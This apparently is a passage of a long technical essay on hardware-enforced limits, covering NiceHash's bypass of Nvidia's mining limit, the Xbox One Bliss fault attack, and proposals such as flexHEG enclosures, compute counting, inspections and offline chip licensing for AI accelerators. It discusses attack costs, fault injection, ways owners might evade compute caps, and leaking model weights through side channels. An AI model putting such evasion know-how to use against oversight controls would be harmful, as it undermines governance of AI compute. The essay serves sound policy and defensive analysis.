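Nvidia extended the revised limit to nearly all its RTX 30 cards. NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, recovered 70% of the normal mining speed in August 2021. On 8 May 2022, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that the company had reached 100% on every limited model except two, and that outside testers had confirmed it. The two exceptions had a third version of the limit. A few weeks later, NiceHash had recovered about 90% of the speed on those too, according to Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB*.

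Even the first partial bypass was worth having. If the limit leaves half the normal speed and a bypass raises it to a share b, the miner recovers the following part of what the limit took away:

(b − 0.5) / 0.5

Nvidia's limit halved mining speed, so a workaround that reaches 70% of normal speed recovers 40% of the loss, and one that reaches 90% recovers 80%. Mujtaba concludes in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Have Been Unlocked* that the limit did little to drive miners away, because they could still get 70 to 80% of normal speed.

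NiceHash didn't reveal its method, presumably to stop Nvidia from blocking it, so outsiders can't be sure which part of the protection failed. The 90% bypass required a recent official Nvidia driver, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. This suggests that the mining program ran on top of Nvidia's signed software and avoided looking like mining. No miner is publicly known to have forged a signature or broken the chip itself.

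Miners had two advantages over Nvidia. A mining program displays its speed, so its developers could see at once whether a change had evaded the detector. Nvidia also had to slow mining without ever slowing a game, which limited how sensitive the detector could be. A rule that let an accelerator run smaller AI models but not train large ones, for example, would have the same two problems, though a large training run might be harder to disguise than a short, repetitive mining calculation.

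### The theft and the end of the limit

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole a large amount of data from Nvidia and threatened to publish it unless the company removed the mining limit. Nvidia kept the limit, and NiceHash announced its full bypass about ten weeks later. NiceHash had been working on the problem for months before the theft, so the timing alone doesn't show that it used any of the stolen data.

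The theft shows that attackers can also target the company itself, which the card's design can't protect. A company that enforces a rule through signed software has to keep its source code, internal test versions and, above all, signing keys away from anyone who wants the rule removed.

The contest over Nvidia's mining limit ended on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Nvidia reportedly dropped the limit from its drivers the following month.

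### A console designed against its owner

Microsoft had more experience of hostile customers than Nvidia did. Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn their money from games, as 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains, so an owner who plays pirated games may leave the maker with a loss. Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* lists the ways owners had broken into the previous model, the Xbox 360: altered firmware for the disc drive in 2006, an attack on the core software in 2007, exposed debug wiring in 2009 and a fault attack on the processor in 2011. Microsoft closed most of these holes with updates, but the fault attack still works and has become cheaper, because a $4 microcontroller now does part of a job that used to need specialised equipment.

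Tony Chen, an engineer on the Xbox team, explained the design of the next console in public talks in 2019. 3mdeb's account of one talk describes the team's assumptions about the owner and its response to each.

| What the owner can do | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| Replace or imitate any part outside the main chip | Trusted only the main chip |
| Watch every wire that leaves the chip | Decrypted games inside the chip, then encrypted them again with another key before storing them in memory |
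| Take over one stage of the start-up sequence | Made each key available only at the stage that needs it |
| Reinstall old software with known holes | Blocked old versions with fuses |
| Pay for an attack that costs less than the games it saves | Aimed to make any attack cost more than ten games, about $600 |

The summary of another talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), includes the console's own working memory among the things its chip can't trust. Intel and AMD instead left memory probes out of scope for servers.

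The team also expected attackers to break some of its software. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes how Microsoft protected each layer separately and changed the keys between versions, so that breaking one version didn't help an attacker decrypt the next. The boot ROM was the only software Microsoft couldn't patch. It contained about 19 kilobytes of code, little enough to review line by line.

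Microsoft judged that altering the chip's 28-nanometre circuitry would cost an owner far too much, but accepted that a well-equipped laboratory might succeed. 3mdeb reports that Chen described a group that bought several consoles, removed the chip's layers one by one and worked out where to drill to defeat the protections. Chen said the same year that nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both accounts can be true, because an attack that needs a laboratory for each console is no use to people who want free games.

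Microsoft later reused the approach in Pluton, a security processor built into PC chips. Microsoft (2020) says Pluton's design came from the Xbox One and helped guard against physical attacks and the discovery of keys.

### The 2024 exploit and the broken boot ROM

In 2024 two developers, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt, released Collateral Damage, an attack that used an ordinary app from Microsoft's store. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, its creators didn't consider it a jailbreak because it gave control only of the virtual machine in which apps run, not of the system underneath. In that respect the layered design worked more or less as intended. The attack still did some harm, because others used it to obtain decrypted copies of games. Microsoft fixed the flaw, withdrew the app and blocked it, according to Xbox One Research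 (2024).

At the RE//verse conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack that defeats the Xbox One's boot ROM with two voltage faults in a single start-up. It gave him control before the console had checked any signature, so he could decrypt all the firmware and run any software at every level. Microsoft can't fix the flaw in consoles it has already sold.

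Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists the ROM's defences: two kinds of signature, isolated areas of memory, error checking on its instructions, disabled debug ports and random delays. Each of Gaasedelen's faults succeeded in about 1% of attempts, so both together succeeded in about one attempt in 10,000, as the simple formula p² predicts. The formula did not hold for Hextree's attack on the RP2350. Finding the right settings for the Xbox One attack had taken millions of restarts.

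AMD helped build the Xbox One's chip and also makes server processors. On those much newer processors, a single fault from a $42 kit was enough to defeat the protection. The Xbox One, which originally cost $499, resisted attack for far longer. Its team had written its own start-up code and designed it to withstand faults.

Bliss works only on the original Xbox One, sold from 2013, and not on the later One S or X (Pure Xbox, *The day has finally arrived*, 2026). Microsoft had kept adding protection against faults to newer hardware. Nobody has reported a comparable break of those models, though this may be partly because few people have tried.

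### Fewer reasons to attack

Skill only partly explains the Xbox One's record. The original Xbox, two generations earlier, used one security system to block everything Microsoft hadn't approved, including Linux, hobbyists' programs and pirated games. Hobbyists who wanted only to run Linux were therefore looking for the same flaw as the pirates. Steil argues in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* that this united three groups of attackers against the system.

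The Xbox One gave hobbyists a legal alternative to hacking. Its Developer Mode lets the owner of an ordinary console run their own software, but not retail games, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. Owners can switch back to play games. Microsoft reportedly offered the mode partly to deter hacking, and it seems to have made an attack like Collateral Damage much less rewarding, since the attack opened the same part of the system that Developer Mode already opened.

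It is hard to say how much this helped. Microsoft promised Developer Mode in 2013 but didn't announce it until 2016, according to TechRadar's *You can finally use your retail Xbox One as a dev kit* (2016), so the console had already gone unhacked for more than two years without it. Several people in a forum discussion started by crtasm, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, point out that many of its games were also available for PCs, where pirates had an easier time. Others reply that the console sold well, that hackers also attack devices for prestige, and that Sony's rival PlayStation 4 was hacked long before. But Sony offered its customers nothing like Developer Mode and had more games that people couldn't play elsewhere, so the comparison can't show whether the Xbox One lasted because it was well engineered or because hackers had less reason to attack it.

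Microsoft has since gone further to accommodate such customers. In October 2026 it announced Xbox Labs, a division that Barr sees as an attempt to embrace people who use AI tools to modify games and consoles (*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, 2026).

Nvidia's limit also spared most customers, and gamers stood to benefit from it, but the miners it did restrict had a lot of money at stake. An AI usage policy could likewise apply only to very large groups of accelerators, so universities and small companies would have no reason to pay for a bypass. A rule that slowed everyone's work would create a much bigger market for bypasses.

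### What a bypass was worth

The inequality F + N·c < N·v makes the two cases easier to compare. Microsoft's own threshold suggests a gain v of about $600 per console. For mining, if an unrestricted card earned $4 a day and the limit halved this, a bypass was worth $2 a day, or $730 a year. The gains per device were therefore similar, and the two cases differed mostly in their costs.

NiceHash could deliver its bypass as a download, so its cost per card, c, was almost nothing. Bliss requires the owner to make several changes to the console's hardware. TechSpot reports speculation that someone might build a modchip, an add-on circuit that performs the attack automatically. But if each attempt took one second, the console would take almost three hours on average to start.

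The next table assumes that finding each attack cost $1 million and that fitting a modchip costs $100. It also includes an AI accelerator, with the $10,000 gain used earlier and a more careful installation that costs $1,000. All these costs are illustrative.

| Device | Gain per device (v) | Cost per device (c) | Devices needed before the attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card with the mining limit, over one year | $730 | $0 | 1,370 |
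| Xbox One while its games were new | $600 | $100 | 2,001 |
| AI accelerator with a usage policy | $10,000 | $1,000 | 112 |

Microsoft sold tens of millions of Xbox Ones, so a modchip could have paid for itself many times over if somebody had found the attack in 2014. The boot ROM delayed an attack until there was little left to gain, as Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One in 2020 and the console's games had become old and cheap. Nvidia's limit lasted for a much smaller part of the time when removing it was worthwhile. Miners regained most of their speed a year before Ethereum mining ended, and all of it on most cards four months before the end.

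An accelerator also loses value with age, so if a policy held for even five or six years, there might be little reason left to break it. But with a gain of $10,000 per chip, more people would be willing to spend heavily to break it early, and they could recover the money from a single smuggled shipment.

A commercial attacker also needs a way to make money from the bypass. NiceHash advertised its bypass openly and could hope to earn money through its customers. Sellers of console modchips risk prosecution under American copyright law, which keeps most businesses out. A ban on bypassing AI usage policies might also deter companies, but not a foreign government, which could pay the $1 million itself without needing to sell the bypass.

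The risk of being locked out of Microsoft's online service also reduces v for a pirated console. The Xbox One proves to the service which console it is and what software it is running. According to a commenter in the discussion that crtasm started, Bliss can fake much of this proof, but Microsoft can still recognise the 2013 model and look for other signs of tampering. The miners didn't need an online service from Nvidia, and the owner of a private data centre wouldn't either.

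AI may now be lowering F, the cost of finding an attack. In October 2026, somebody reportedly jailbroke Nintendo's Switch 2, a console with an Nvidia processor, with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Mirchandani (2026) writes in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that the result has limitations and is "not a one-click hack". The jailbreak doesn't show that AI can defeat a boot ROM, and fault attacks still require equipment and physical access to a chip. But much of the work on Bliss was interpreting faint signals and searching through millions of attempts, which AI agents could probably speed up. If they cut the cost of finding an attack on an accelerator from $1 million to $100,000, the attack would start to pay at 12 chips instead of 112.

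## A sealed enclosure for AI accelerators: the flexHEG proposal

Nvidia and Microsoft each enforced their own rules on their own products, but rival governments that agree on a rule would need a device that they can all inspect and none of them controls. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a proposal for such a device. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple outlined it in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024). ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a fuller series, published in April 2025.

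The design has two parts. A guarantee processor, a small computer separate from the accelerator, checks what the accelerator does. A tamper-protected enclosure surrounds them both. The guarantee processor can be limited to helping the owner prove claims to others, such as how much computation went into a model, or it can also block uses that break a rule.

Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was for each device to enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, with flawless software and an impenetrable casing, so that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* drops this goal for early versions, because a chip's arithmetic doesn't reveal malicious intent and nobody could justify so much trust in a new device. Inspectors would have to examine some of the devices, so they would need a register of owners and locations.

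### The guarantee processor and the interlock

A separate processor can be small and simple, and its makers can publish the design without revealing the accelerator's secrets. Petrie and Aarne want it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell GPU. It could then repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results.

A processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside its data path is easy to fool, because the owner can feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The interlock can record the traffic, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and block anything that breaks a rule. Its design also depends little on the accelerator's inner workings, so it is easier to adapt to new accelerators.

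The closer the interlock sits to the accelerator's core, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting all its NVLink traffic would therefore take this share of its capacity:

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

| Traffic that passes through the interlock | Data per second on an H100 | Encryption work as a share of the GPU's capacity |
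|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 GB | 3.4% |
| PCIe, to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated circuits would do this work, so the GPU wouldn't necessarily slow down by these amounts. Ansari says it is an open question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. The estimate answers only part of that question, because it covers encryption but not delay.

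Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the interlock in the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can make this card, and Amazon already fits its own to Nvidia's racks. However, the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink without using the card, so the interlock could miss much of what happens inside the rack. The card could also read the GPUs' memory directly, but a skilled owner might alter the other components that this data passes through.

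### Counting operations across many chips

The proposal describes one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Policymakers use this number as a rough measure of a model's capability. As O'Gara and colleagues note, an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and no single accelerator can measure the total computation. The owner's report isn't enough either, because a company could claim that most of its data centre was serving customers while the whole site was training one model. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed to its data.

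1. The accelerator powers down for long enough to lose everything in its memory. Its interlock then picks a new identity number and sets its own count to zero.
2. The interlock raises its own count as the accelerator works.
3. Before it sends data to another accelerator, it sends its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock merges the two logs. If both contain an entry for the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
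5. The interlock adds up all the entries. If the total reaches the limit, it halts the work.

If Lᵢ is the receiver's entry for accelerator i and Mᵢ is the sender's, the merged entry and the total are

Lᵢ = max(Lᵢ, Mᵢ), total = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + …

Suppose that accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | A's log | B's log |
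|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

A's log now correctly adds up to 3,000. If each accelerator kept only one running total, A would add the 3,000 from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice.

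A log for a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes. That adds 3% to a one-gigabyte message, but it would make a 10-megabyte message four times as large. Petrie and Aarne suggest merging the entries for whole groups of accelerators where necessary.

The owner could try to cheat by saving a half-trained model, restarting the accelerators and loading the model again as if it were ordinary training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect samples of incoming data and approve their hashes, or the interlock could accept only data that had existed for some time. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or more than two years. A delay of a few seconds might be enough for parallel runs, because accelerators that train a model together exchange data constantly.

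The total is only as reliable as each accelerator's own count. The interlock could take that count from the accelerator's internal counters, from the programs it receives or from its power consumption, and an owner might be able to falsify any one of these.

Most other rules need more information than a count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full description of the work would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator. For 100,000 accelerators, that is a gigabyte a second, too much for every device to keep a copy. Petrie and Aarne consider automatic checks on such descriptions the most valuable research goal, though even a perfect description wouldn't reveal the user's purpose. A model that searches software for security holes performs much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

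### Rules that several parties must sign

An Nvidia GPU accepts firmware signed by one company. A guarantee processor could instead install an update only after verifying signatures from k of n listed parties, for example three of five governments. Small changes, such as adjusting a limit within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing all the software.

A higher k makes updates easier to block, because any n − k + 1 parties can block one by refusing to sign. With five governments, it takes three to block an update if the rule requires three signatures, but only two if it requires four. Those two could also hold up the repair of a security flaw. A lower k lets a smaller coalition approve updates, and because an update can change the list of signers, that coalition could permanently exclude everyone else.

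Owners might ignore an update that tightened a rule, so the designers suggest that the guarantee processor stop the accelerator unless it receives updates regularly, perhaps every three months. But any group able to block updates could then shut down every accelerator by refusing to sign them. A permanent fallback mode with lower performance would reduce this threat, but if that mode had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the owner's cooperation.

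### How large to make the enclosure

The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. In an NVL72 rack, each tray holds four GPUs. Petrie and Aarne's arguments lead to roughly this comparison:

| Boundary | Maintenance | Surface to defend | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | A failure costs one accelerator | Smallest; an attacker would probably need an ion-beam machine, but all data leaving the chip needs encryption | Slowest, because the chip's manufacturer has to build it in |
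| Board | A failure costs one accelerator | Also includes the board's wiring and connectors | Slow, because each model needs its own design |
| Tray | A failure may affect four GPUs | Larger; one break exposes four GPUs | Faster, because trays have standard sizes |
| Rack | Failures are frequent | Largest; one break exposes 72 GPUs | Fastest of the four |

The designers also suggest putting a protected chip inside a larger enclosure, so that an attacker would have to get through the outer wall before bringing in the equipment needed to attack the chip.

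Adding the protection quickly matters because accelerators stay in use for years. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to build it into all leading designs. Older accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers started now, protected chips would replace them for that work between mid-2030 and late 2034. The proposal's target was 2027, which is why it focuses so heavily on parts that can be added to existing servers.

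### Getting 1,200 watts through a sealed wall

The enclosure has to let out a B200's 1,200 watts of heat without letting in a probe. One option is to run the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. If the chip can be at most 60 °C hotter than its coolant, the thermal resistance of everything between them must not exceed

60 °C / 1,200 W = 0.05 °C per watt

A security layer with a thermal resistance of only 0.01 °C per watt would use a fifth of this allowance and make the chip 12 °C hotter. The layer must therefore be extremely thin and conduct heat very well, which is hard to combine with a mesh of sensing wires.

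The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, so that air or liquid has to cross the wall. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, the four GPUs in a tray need about 24,000 litres of air a minute but only seven litres of water. An air-cooled enclosure therefore needs large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio waves to detect whether anyone has disturbed the foam.

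For liquid cooling, pipes could cross the wall through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall, so no pipe would need to enter. This seems the most promising way to seal a tray completely, but technicians couldn't reach the pump or its seals. Petrie and Aarne offer these as ideas and report no tests of them at 1,200 watts.

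### When one chip in a sealed tray fails

Large clusters need frequent maintenance. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or at most about 363 of the 466 interruptions of all kinds. That is up to 0.15 a year per GPU, 0.6 per tray of four GPUs and 11 per rack of 72. Some of these faults would have cleared after a restart, but a rack that nobody may open would still need to tolerate failures.

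Petrie and Aarne's solution is to leave dead accelerators in place and install more than the owner needs, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. Suppose that 2% of accelerators fail permanently each year. Over five years, the chance that all four in a tray survive is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

A rack of 72 accelerators would lose about seven by the end of the fifth year, and its loss of computing capacity over the whole period would average about 5%. Failures alone would use up the 5% that Petrie and Aarne allow for protection required by regulation. A tray would lose the same share of its accelerators, but its owner could replace it without disturbing the other trays.

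The working accelerators also have to keep communicating when others fail. This is easier in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips form a grid and one dead chip blocks a route. A failed power supply or processor could disable a whole tray, however many spare accelerators it had.

The owner could be allowed to open the enclosure under supervision, but a repair visit would then be a good opportunity for tampering. Petrie and Aarne want researchers to find out how much maintenance accelerators need before anyone settles on a design.

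### Four kinds of attacker

Petrie and Aarne describe four situations, which differ in who attacks and whether the attacker minds getting caught.

| Use | Attacker | Likely resources | What the enclosure has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company that cheats secretly | A few trusted employees | Leave traces that inspectors can find |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state that cheats secretly | Perhaps hundreds of specialists | Leave traces, even though the state may have helped design the device |
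| Enforcing a treaty | A state that openly breaks it | Perhaps thousands of specialists | Disable the accelerator before the attacker gets control |
| Protecting a company's AI models | Outside thieves or a rogue employee | Varies | Protect every device, because one may be enough to steal a model |

A company that tampered with its accelerators would risk exposure by whistleblowers, but a sizeable conspiracy is still possible. Dozens of Volkswagen employees, for example, helped rig the company's cars to pass emissions tests. A company might also tamper with a few accelerators and report them lost.

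Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, including IBM's, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. That cost is c in the earlier inequality, and without it nobody can say whether the enclosure would enforce a treaty. Suppose a state owns 100,000 sealed accelerators, values each at $30,000 once freed, and spends $500 million on finding an attack. The research comes to $5,000 per accelerator, so the attack pays if freeing each one costs less than $25,000. A state that couldn't buy replacements might put the value much higher.

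By the same figures, a larger enclosure would be worth the same to the defender only if it cost $100,000 to open a sealed tray of four accelerators, or $1.8 million to open a rack of 72.

### What exists so far

No one has yet shown a complete flexHEG accelerator. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator by precisely measuring its power consumption, which demonstrates one source of evidence but not an interlock or a sealed enclosure. A project page in a directory run by the technology company Protocol Labs describes open, tamper-proof hardware that would enforce policies on AI chips. The team reports demonstrating prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and raising initial funding from philanthropists. Showing a prototype at a conference is a much weaker test than letting outsiders attack it, as Raspberry Pi did.

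TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware that it says prevent changes to a chip even at the scale of nanometres. It hopes to serve companies that want to protect their models and governments that want to enforce rules. An independent attack on the enclosures would be a better guide to their strength than the company's description.

Ansari rates such proposals on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven system.

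| Mechanism | Rating | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | 7–9 |
| Register of AI chips | Near-term | 4–6 |
| FlexHEG | Requires research and development | 2–3 |
| Training runs that start only when several parties approve | Speculative | 1 |

The low rating for flexHEG seems fair for the whole system, though some parts are more developed. RAND, an American research organisation, was also cautious in a 2024 report that Ansari quotes. It called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary possesses them, and noted that the H100's existing security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

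An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to reach level 5 or 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. That is 1% of the price of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, so the research would cost little compared with the lost capacity and extra hardware that owners would face later. The essay draws on the flexHEG reports and argues that the market won't build the system by itself, because no company has the right combination of skills, money and incentives. But companies do want to protect their models from theft, and an enclosure developed for that purpose could later enforce rules too.

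### Who makes the enclosure?

A government has little reason to trust a sealed box from a rival. The maker could hide a back door in it, or a weakness that only its own specialists know how to exploit. The designers propose publishing the guarantee processor's plans and letting each side pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the plans. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. A single processor with a back door then couldn't approve a forbidden use, but each additional supplier might also sabotage the system.

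Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, doubt that inspection can provide enough assurance. They cite a survey of ways to check how chips are designed and made, which found that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A hidden change to the circuitry can't be repaired after delivery. Combining several techniques would help, but Petrie and Aarne accept that subtle weaknesses in a complicated enclosure may be very hard to rule out.

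### Power over other countries' chips

Most countries buy their accelerators from abroad, and a device that can stop these chips gives someone else power over the importing country's economy. Ansari expects such countries to resist and considers this a political problem that better engineering can't solve. The designers acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be badly abused. They would require several major states to approve every rule, so that no single government could use the system for its own ends.

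This protects the major states better than others. A country that isn't among the signers has no vote. The designers also concede that countries that make advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the enclosure, whereas countries that import chips would have no other supplier.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks hardware like flexHEG could help poorer countries. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes notes that many countries can't train their own AI models and depend on ones that anyone can download and run. Gomes fears that rich countries will restrict access to these models, but there would be less reason to do so if the hardware could prove that people were using them safely. Gomes also lists remaining problems, including the many older chips without such hardware and the risk to civil liberties.

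The designers' other answer is to leave out enforcement altogether. The guarantee processor would prove what a country had done, and other governments would decide how to respond. Their simple model suggests that such an agreement could last if cheating gave a country at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth no more than 1.5 times as much as keeping the balance of power. The figures are easy to follow if losing is worth nothing and keeping the agreement is worth 1. The expected value of cheating is then

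0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

At these limits a country gains almost nothing by cheating, but a government that was less worried about a catastrophe, or more confident of winning, would conclude that it had more to gain.

### Seals, network taps and inspectors

If the aim is only to catch cheating, sealing every accelerator may be unnecessary. Petrie and Aarne themselves recommend starting with tamper-evident seals, locks and cameras, which they think engineers could adapt to data centres within one to three years. Some Cold War seals turned out to be possible to defeat, but a cheat would have to defeat many seals without leaving a trace.

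Random inspections make that difficult. Suppose a government secretly alters 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. By the same calculation as for cutting open IBM's modules, inspectors who examine 300 at random and recognise every altered one have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the altered ones, the chance is still 78%. Ansari argues that AI agreements, like nuclear inspections, should aim for this kind of assurance rather than for a device that nobody can break.

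Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables into and out of the data centre. A device at the boundary hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Optical splitters let the owner see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. The owner stores the original data. Later the inspectors pick a hash, and the owner must supply the corresponding data to a separate, secure facility, which repeats the calculation. If the results match often enough, the inspectors can conclude that little computing time was left for secret work.

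The team's deliberately pessimistic estimate is that a site with 100,000 GPUs would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives to store a year of data, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The method makes it hard to get the results of secret computation out, but doesn't directly stop the computation. It works only if all traffic passes through the monitored cables.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the American AI-safety institute MIRI, examines whether inspectors could close off other routes. It proposes metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, together with sensors, guards and surprise inspections. The enclosures have doors so technicians can make repairs. The parts would cost an estimated 1% or less of the price of the equipment inside, though the estimate comes from a three-week study, not a working installation.

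The plan is cheap partly because it tolerates small leaks. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The plan also assumes that the owner will let inspectors in and wants to avoid getting caught. A government that decides to break the agreement openly can send the inspectors home and keep using its accelerators. Preventing this would require an enclosure that disables the accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat that version of flexHEG.

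## Chips that stop without a signed licence

Under offline licensing, an accelerator does a limited amount of work, then stops until an authority approves more. This is simpler than FlexHEG, which depends on an enclosure that a state could probably defeat and on software that can identify what an accelerator is doing. Offline licensing doesn't have to distinguish allowed from forbidden work, so the accelerator's owner can't get past the limit by disguising a computation, as miners apparently did with Nvidia's cards.

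The licence is a small signed file, unrelated to the legal permit an exporter needs. "Offline" means that the chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can carry the files back and forth by email or even on a disk. The basic exchange works like this:

1. The chip generates a large random number, called a nonce, that it has never used before.
2. The owner sends the number to the authority.
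3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key and confirms that the number is the one it generated, which rules out old licences.
5. The chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance and subtracts from it while working. At zero, it stops.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives an example of a licence worth 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At two billion ticks a second, it would last

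10¹⁵ / (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or almost six days

O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could count, such as energy, memory traffic or arithmetic operations. Counting several at once would make a falsified meter easier to notice.

### Why the chip stops by default

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a deadman's switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing. The chip stops without a signed licence that only the authority can supply, so its holder can't keep it running by blocking messages. A chip that ran until it received a signed "off" command would be harder to stop, because its holder could block the command by unplugging the network or putting the chip in a shielded room, and the authority may not know where a smuggled chip is.

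In that design, the allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs an accelerator ends up with one that won't compute.

### A version for chips already sold

James Petrie, one of the flexHEG designers, has published two versions of the idea. The 2024 version needs only a firmware update. It relies on secure boot and rollback protection, both of which the H100 has, to stop the owner from running firmware without the licence check. Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a first working implementation in three months and a more robust one in six.

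This version normally uses serial numbers instead of random ones. Each licence names one chip, and that chip accepts only a licence with a higher serial number than the last one it used. The chip has to store that number in memory the owner can't change. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits.

If a chip has 100 fuses and burns one for each licence, a licence would have to last 18 days on average for the fuses to cover five years. The chip also loses the rest of its licence when it powers off, so one that restarted every week would run out of fuses in less than two years. Petrie's fallback is the random-number exchange, which needs no permanent memory but requires a new answer from the authority at every start.

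Serial numbers also let an owner save up licences and keep the chip running after the authority stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the authority send new licences only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones.

The main weakness is that one program decides whether the chip can run. A fault that gets past secure boot could remove the licence check. A faulty release signed by the manufacturer could do the same on every chip that still accepts it, and Nvidia has published a driver that mistakenly lifted its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to work unreliably across thousands of chips. But a $42 kit was enough to break AMD's security processor, so the cost and reliability of an attack depend heavily on how well the particular chip resists faults.

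### Thousands of locks in one chip

The 2025 version puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the die. Each has its own random-number generator, signature checker and allowance, and each performs a small operation that the chip needs. A block might send data left or right depending on the first bit of the data's address. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops performing its operation, and any calculation that relies on it fails.

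Because the block does the work itself, an attacker can't simply remove it, and there is no single "enabled" signal to force. An ordinary controller on the chip collects the random numbers and distributes the licences, and it needs no special protection because it can't forge a signature.

| | Firmware version (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | One program | Thousands of separate circuits |
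| Chips already sold | Can receive it as an update | Can't receive it |
| If secure boot fails | The owner can remove the check | The blocks still work |
| Authority's public key | In the firmware, so an update can replace it | In the wiring, so nobody can replace it |

### Checking the arithmetic

A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors each, that makes 36,000, which the paper rounds up to 40,000 to cover the rest of the block. With 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

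40,000 × 10,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The calculation is correct, but Ansari thinks a block of 40,000 transistors may be too small once designers add protection against side channels and faults. Side channels matter little for the main design, because a circuit that only checks signatures holds no secret for them to reveal. Protection against faults would take up space, but even blocks four times as large would use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

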